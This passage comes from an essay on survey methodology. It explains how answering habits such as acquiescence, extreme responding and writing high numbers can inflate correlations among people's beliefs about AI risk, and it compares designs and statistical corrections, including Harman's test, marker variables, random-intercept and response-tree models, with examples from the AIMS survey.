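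Anonymity should reduce respondents' wish to sound as worried, or as calm, as their colleagues. But Podsakoff and colleagues cite evidence that complete anonymity can make people answer less accurately and less carefully, presumably because they feel less accountable. Anonymity also makes it hard to link one person's answers across sessions, unless respondents use a code that doesn't identify them.

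### Three claims in three formats

Campbell and Fiske's approach combines several of these ideas. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI will exist by 2040, whether people will lose control of an AI system by 2060, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. For each claim, respondents rate their agreement, give a probability as a percentage, and place the claim in a list of events with known probabilities.

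Respondents answer in each format in a separate session, a few weeks apart, and each is randomly assigned one of the six possible orders. This keeps any one format from always coming when respondents are fresh or always following the same earlier answers. Because everyone answers in every format, no correlation combines people who saw different versions.

Nine answers per person give 36 correlations of three kinds. The table shows the expected correlation for each kind, assuming as before that the trait accounts for 41% of the variance and the method for 24%.

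| Pair of answers | Number of correlations | Beliefs correlate at 0.50, no method effect | Beliefs correlate at 0.50, method effect | Unrelated beliefs, method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim, different formats | 9 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Different claims, same format | 9 | 0.205 | 0.445 | 0.24 |
| Different claims, different formats | 18 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0 |

If answers to two claims correlate at 0.445 in the same format and at 0.205 across formats, the difference of 0.24 suggests a method effect. The cross-format correlation is free of that effect, but it understates the correlation between the beliefs. Dividing 0.205 by the trait share of 0.41 corrects for this and gives a correlation of 0.50.

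The researcher can estimate the trait share by asking about the same claim in two formats, rather than borrowing the 41% from workplace studies. A belief correlates perfectly with itself, so the correlation between the two answers estimates that share. If people change their minds between sessions, this same-claim correlation falls, and so does the correlation between different claims. Dividing the different-claim correlation by the same-claim one still gives roughly the right answer as long as opinions on all the claims are about equally changeable.

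All of this assumes that the formats' method effects are unrelated, but someone who avoids extreme answers may do so with percentages, agreement scales and lists alike. If the method effects of different formats correlated at 0.5, they would add 0.12 to every correlation across formats. The corrected figure would then be 0.325 ÷ 0.53, or 0.61, instead of 0.50, and two unrelated beliefs would seem to correlate at 0.23 after correction. The assumption is safer when the formats differ more. Percentages and odds would be a poor choice for two of the three formats, because both ask for a number and people may bring the same habits to both.

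The method may also affect some claims more than others. *Are Biasing Factors Idiosyncratic to Measures?* (2023) concludes that potential biases affected three measures of work stress differently, even though all three belonged to the same field. It is therefore better to estimate a separate trait share for each claim (t₁ and t₂) and divide the correlation across formats by √(t₁t₂). With shares of 0.50 for AGI by 2040 and 0.30 for a catastrophe, a correlation of 0.205 becomes 0.53.

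The procedure would not remove the effect of general pessimism, because pessimists would answer pessimistically in every format. A fourth claim, about a good but unlikely outcome, would help to identify this effect, but each person would have to give three more answers.

The design also needs many respondents, because dividing by the trait share magnifies sampling error. With 111 people, as in Field's survey, a correlation of 0.205 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.38. Dividing by 0.41 widens the interval to 0.05 to 0.92, which excludes very little. With 1,000 people, it would be about 0.35 to 0.64.

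## Which statistical corrections work on data already collected?

Few AI surveys use designs like these, and researchers can't add a second format or a reversed statement once the data are collected, so they can only correct the answers statistically. How well that works depends more on whether the survey happened to include questions that separate what respondents believe from how they habitually answer than on how sophisticated the model is.

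### Two explanations for the same correlations

Suppose a survey asks for the chance of five unlikely disasters, all as percentages, and every pair of answers correlates at 0.30. A model with one factor reproduces this pattern exactly:

answer = √0.30 × factor + √0.70 × remainder

If one factor explains 30% of the variance in each answer and the remainders are unrelated to one another, any two answers correlate at √0.30 × √0.30, or 0.30. Software can estimate how strongly each answer depends on the factor, but it can't identify what the factor is. It could be general pessimism, which is a shared disposition, or a habit of writing high numbers, which is a method factor.

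| Share of variance from pessimism | Share from the habit | Correlation between two disasters | Correlation between a disaster and unlikely good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All three explanations predict the same ten correlations between disasters, so adding ten thousand respondents or five more disasters would not help to choose between them. Adding a single question about unlikely good news would help, as the last column shows. Real correlations vary more than these, but that variation doesn't settle which explanation is right, since pessimism and the habit could each affect some answers more than others.

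Psychologists often use a bifactor model, which has one general factor behind all the answers and additional factors behind groups of answers. A good fit is weak evidence that the general factor is real, because a bifactor model can fit a wide range of very different data, including implausible patterns. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues make this point about research on mental illness, where hundreds of studies have reported a general factor behind all symptoms, mostly because the model fits the data well. The same would be true of a general "AI worry" factor.

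Personality researchers have a similar dispute about why people who describe themselves favourably on one trait tend to do so on others. Some attribute this to a real disposition, and others think people rate themselves generously on every trait. The psychologist Schimmack suggests comparing questionnaire ratings with characteristics measured in some other way. For AI risk, a researcher could check whether people who give high estimates have also changed jobs or given money because of them.

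### Harman's single-factor test

Harman's single-factor test, the most popular check for common method variance, does not account for this problem. A researcher puts all the questions into a factor analysis and looks at the first factor, which is the one that explains the most variance. If it explains less than half, the researcher infers that method bias is not a concern.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, applied the test to opinions about AI from 1,099 US adults who took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in mid-2023. Perceived risk from AI correlated at 0.64 with support for banning advanced AI, and people rated both on seven-point agreement scales. One factor accounted for 37% of the variance. Because this was below the 50% threshold, the researchers considered method bias less of a concern, but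 they acknowledged that such tests are "not definitive" and said they were following the norms of their field.

Some arithmetic shows how little the threshold means. If k questions all correlate at r, the first component in the simplest version of the test accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If 20 questions about unrelated beliefs share a method that makes every pair correlate at 0.24, the first component explains only 28% of the variance. That is below the 50% cutoff in Harman's single-factor test, so the survey passes even though the method produced every correlation. A survey of 20 questions that all measure one strongly held opinion, correlate at 0.60 and have no method variance fails, because the share is 62%. The result also depends on the number of questions. If all the correlations are 0.40, a survey with five questions fails at 52%, while one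 with 20 passes at 43%.

Published results show the same weakness. In a review of 1,619 sources, Howard and colleagues found that the first factor's share of the variance varied with the number of questions, but did not differ between studies that relied on one source, occasion or method and studies that used several. *Zombie Diagnostic Tests that Refuse to Die* (Huynh and Chin, 2026) reviewed the test's use in information systems research and found no case in which it had detected method variance.

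Bozionelos and Simmering argue from the simulation in *Common methods variance detection in business research* (2016) that only very large method effects matter. If so, a test this blunt might be good enough. Baumgartner and colleagues dispute their claim about method effects and strongly recommend against the test. Podsakoff and colleagues also recommend against it, and they reject a newer version that checks whether a one-factor model fits worse than the researcher's own model, because a worse fit only shows that the survey measures more than one thing.

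For AIMS, the published method shares are more informative than the 37%. The largest method share in the seven analyses was 32%, with a trait share of 46%. Perceived risk and support for bans are averages of four and three statements, respectively. Averaging cancels some of the random error, which would raise the method share to about 38%. Two unrelated opinions would then correlate at about 0.38 from method effects alone, well below the observed 0.64. Unless method effects in AIMS were far larger than in those studies, some of the correlation must come from people's actual opinions.

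### Adjusting with a marker

A marker does the same job as a control forecast, but it can be any unrelated question that resembles the questions under study in form. Lindell and Whitney proposed in 2001 that any correlation between the marker and those questions must come from the shared method, and that researchers can remove it with a simple formula:

adjusted r = (r − rₘ) ÷ (1 − rₘ)

Here r is the observed correlation between two answers, and rₘ is the marker's correlation with them. Subtracting rₘ removes the method's contribution to the correlation. Dividing by 1 − rₘ is necessary because the method also contributed to the variance of each answer. If two AI forecasts correlate at 0.45 and the marker correlates with them at 0.20, the adjusted correlation is (0.45 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 0.31.

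Random error still weakens the adjusted correlation, so it differs from the correlation between the beliefs. In the earlier example with a method share of 24%, beliefs that correlated at 0.50 produced an observed correlation of 0.445. Adjusting with a perfect marker would reduce that to 0.27. A researcher might then conclude that the survey had greatly exaggerated the link, although the unadjusted figure was closer to the true 0.50.

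The formula also assumes that the method affects the marker as much as it affects the other questions. Suppose the marker is a forecast of rain, and a habit accounts for 36% of the variance in two forecasts of extinction but only 4% in the marker, because most people's answers about rain are far from zero. The habit then adds 0.36 to the correlation between the two extinction forecasts, but the marker correlates with each of them at only √(0.36 × 0.04), or 0.12. The formula would reduce an observed correlation of 0.45 to 0.38, when it should be reduced to 0.14.

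Small samples also make the adjustment imprecise. With 111 respondents, as in Field's survey, a marker correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.37. The adjusted correlation could then be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.44, even if the unadjusted correlation of 0.45 were exactly right.

Many AI surveys contain another risk forecast that could serve as the marker, but adjusting for it may remove real pessimism as well as the habit of writing high numbers. Suppose forecasts of nuclear war correlate with the AI forecasts at 0.20, with pessimism contributing 0.12 and the habit contributing 0.08. Removing only the habit would lower the correlation between the AI forecasts from 0.45 to (0.45 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92, or 0.40. The usual adjustment, which also removes the pessimism, lowers it to 0.31.

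The correction can work better if the survey also asks for a forecast of unlikely good news. Pessimism lowers that forecast, so if pessimism and the habit are both just as strong there, it correlates with the AI forecasts at −0.12 + 0.08, or −0.04. The average of 0.20 and −0.04 is 0.08, which is the habit's contribution alone.

According to Podsakoff and colleagues, an ideal marker is chosen in advance, has no theoretical link with the other variables, and resembles them in content and format. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation*, a review of 398 articles and 41 dissertations, found that researchers often choose inappropriate markers. Picking a marker from a finished dataset because it has a low correlation is especially risky. In AIMS, an index of trust in government correlated with support for bans at only −0.01, but this doesn't show that the method had no effect, because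 real influences probably cancelled out. When Bullock and colleagues held trust in AI and in AI companies constant, people who trusted government more were more supportive of bans.

These problems make the most reassuring result hard to interpret. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* reanalysed 216 correlations with the marker technique and put the inflation at about 0.10 or less. That could easily be right for information systems research, but a weak marker would also produce a low estimate. A marker also can't detect people's efforts to make their answers about AI consistent with one another, because they have no reason to make their answer to an unrelated question fit. For the same reason, the correction doesn't remove correlation that arises because people really do infer one belief about AI from another, which is an advantage here.

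### Markers inside a factor model

Williams and co-authors developed a more flexible version in *Method Variance and Marker Variables* (2010). It uses several marker questions to define a marker factor and lets that factor influence each of the other questions in the survey. The researcher then compares models in which the marker factor has no effect on the other questions, affects them all equally, or can affect each by a different amount. If the model with varying effects fits clearly better than the one with equal effects, the simple formula's assumption of equal effects is wrong. A final comparison tests whether allowing for the marker changes the correlations between the beliefs.

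This version also separates out random error, so its correlations are closer to those between the beliefs themselves. It normally needs several questions about each belief. A survey with one question about when AGI will arrive and one about extinction is not enough to fit the model, whatever its sample size.

Instead of using a marker, some researchers add a factor that influences every survey question. This brings back the identification problem, since the extra factor can absorb real opinion. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a simulation in which the technique was right about whether method variance was present only about 41% of the time. They favour measuring a specific response habit directly, for example by counting how often each person agrees with a wide range of unrelated statements, and including that measure in the model.

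### Modelling the habit of agreeing

If a survey has statements worded in both directions, a random-intercept model can estimate acquiescence without a separate measure. The model extends the earlier formula for a personal shift towards agreement:

answer = statement's average + loading × worry + personal shift + random error

Before any reverse scoring, the loading is positive for "AI is dangerous" and negative for "AI is harmless", while the shift affects responses to both in the same way. This shift, which varies from person to person, is the "random intercept". With two statements that measure worry equally well, the model does what averaging correlations did for Field's clusters, but it can also handle many statements that measure worry unequally well.

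Without balanced wording, the model can't easily separate worry from the acquiescence shift, because both raise every correlation. Software may still separate them if some statements have stronger loadings than others, but the estimate then depends entirely on the assumption that acquiescence moves every answer by the same amount. Hill and Roberts found that people agree more readily with claims that suit their side, which is a good reason to doubt this assumption.

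AIMS has some of the balance the model requires. Respondents rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose". On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages for two exact opposites should add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so people leaned towards agreement by about 0.15 points per statement. This average is small, but it doesn't show how much the tendency varied between people.

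The survey's trust statements, such as "I trust chatbots", allow a rough estimate of how much acquiescence adds to the 0.64 correlation between perceived risk and support for bans. People who agreed with the trust statements were less likely to see AI as risky (r = −0.43) or to support bans (r = −0.38), an average correlation of about −0.41. If trust were the opposite of worry, and all three scores measured the same opinion equally well, acquiescence's contribution would be the average of 0.64 and −0.41, or about 0.12. Removing it would lower the correlation between perceived risk and support for bans to 0.52. But someone can trust a chatbot and still fear more advanced AI, which weakens the negative correlations without any acquiescence, so 0.12 is probably too high. The AIMS data are public, so anyone could test this properly.

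### Splitting one answer into several decisions

Item response tree models deal with extreme responding by treating each answer as the result of several decisions. On a five-point scale, a person first decides whether to take a side, then which side, and then how strongly.

| Answer | Takes a side? | Which side? | End point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | Yes | Disagree | Yes |
| Disagree | Yes | Disagree | No |
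| Neutral | No | | |
| Agree | Yes | Agree | No |
| Strongly agree | Yes | Agree | Yes |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the decisions along its path. Suppose two people each take a side 90% of the time and, when they do, agree 80% of the time. One then chooses the end point half the time and the other a tenth of the time. The first will answer "strongly agree" 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) and the second about 7%. In the tree, they are equally inclined to agree but differ in how often they choose end points. A researcher can then correlate opinions using mainly the decision about which side to take.

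People who choose "strongly agree" often do strongly agree. Someone who is terrified of AI and someone who is mildly concerned may agree and disagree with the same statements, and a model that attributes every end-point answer to habit would erase the difference between them. It is safer to estimate the habit from statements about several subjects, including some on which the person has no strong views. The tree model does not correct for acquiescence unless the wording is also balanced, because a habit of agreeing affects which side a person chooses.

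### Subtracting each person's average

A simpler correction subtracts each person's average answer from each of their answers. Someone who gives five disasters 10%, 12%, 8%, 15% and 5% has an average of 10%, so the corrected values are 0, 2, −2, 5 and −5. Someone whose answers were all 10 percentage points higher would get the same corrected values.

But the five new values always add up to zero for every person, so their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum is the total of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. With five answers there are ten pairs. If each new value has variance v and the average covariance is c, then

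5v + 20c = 0

so c = −v ÷ 4. The average correlation is therefore −0.25, whatever people believe. If the original answers all correlated at 0.60, subtracting the averages makes every correlation −0.25. If they were all unrelated, it does the same. With k questions the figure is −1 ÷ (k − 1), as it is for rankings, and the method has the same limits.

Subtracting each respondent's average answer to separate control questions avoids the forced negative correlation but adds noise. In an invented example, an answering habit accounts for 24% of the variance in every answer, and beliefs are unrelated. Two AI forecasts then correlate at 0.24. Subtracting the average of four control forecasts from both removes the habit but adds the same noise to each, so they still correlate at 0.20. Regressing each forecast on the control average and correlating the residuals leaves a correlation of 0.12. Bringing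 either figure close to zero would take far more than four controls.

When a survey asks the same question over many months, a researcher can subtract each person's average answer from their answer in each month. Podsakoff and colleagues report that this removes practically all stable differences between people, including response tendencies, but not passing moods. It also removes personality, including any lasting pessimism. In the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, this method could show whether forecasters raise their risk estimates when they bring their AGI dates forward. If they do, they may be inferring one from the other, although news about AI could change both.

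### Raw percentages, logarithms and ranks

Before correlating probabilities, a researcher has to choose a scale, and that choice can matter more than any of these corrections. In the invented examples below, beliefs about two dangers are unrelated, a typical answer is 1%, and about two thirds of ordinary respondents answer within a factor of three of that.

| What some respondents do on both questions | Raw | Logarithms | Ranks |
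|---|---|---|---|
| 10% write 50 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 20% write 0, which the researcher replaces with 0.1% for the logarithm | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 20% write 0, which the researcher replaces with 0.0001% for the logarithm | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Half write a tenth of what others with the same belief would write | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

In the first row, a subgroup answers 50, and using ranks limits the resulting distortion. In the other rows, raw percentages distort the correlations least, because 1% and any smaller probability differ by at most one percentage point. For the same reason, raw percentages would miss real disagreement about small probabilities.

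Zero has no logarithm, so a researcher who uses logarithms has to replace each zero with some small number, and that arbitrary number can determine the result. In the table, it changes the correlation from 0.44 to 0.93. Ranks avoid this problem because they treat a zero as the lowest answer. They are therefore a sensible default for estimates of extinction, but the last row shows that they don't correct for some respondents' habit of giving proportionally lower numbers.

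If the raw correlation is high and the rank correlation is low, a few large answers are probably responsible, and a plot will show whose they are. If the correlations are similar, a handful of people probably isn't driving the result, but a widespread response style still could be.

Excluding careless respondents is often worthwhile, but dropping everyone with high answers to both of the questions being correlated will weaken the correlation whether or not those people were careless. It is better to use signs of carelessness from elsewhere in the survey, such as strong agreement with both the "support" and the "oppose" statement in AIMS, or a higher probability for extinction from AI than for extinction from any cause. Identical answers to a row of statements expressing worry are weaker evidence, since a worried person could mean all of them.

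### An order of checks

The checks on an existing AI survey are best done in roughly this order, because a mistake in an early check can spoil the later ones.

1. Separate people who saw different versions of a question, and separate experts from other forecasters. Calculate correlations within each group before combining anything.
2. Plot each pair of answers, and for probabilities compare raw, logarithmic and rank correlations. Try more than one replacement for zero.
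3. Repeat the analysis without respondents who contradict themselves elsewhere in the survey, and report both results.
4. Look for anything that could separate belief from habit, such as reversed statements, forecasts of good news, an unrelated forecast or the same belief in another format. If the survey has none of these, report a range instead of a correction. An observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.39 if the method contributes 0.10, and 0.28 if it contributes 0.24.
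5. If there is something to work with, choose the model that suits it: a random intercept for balanced statements, a response tree for end points, or a marker for a suitable unrelated question. It helps to settle on the model before seeing what it does to the result.
6. Subtract personal averages only to find out which fears go together relative to the others, or to study how people's answers change over several surveys.
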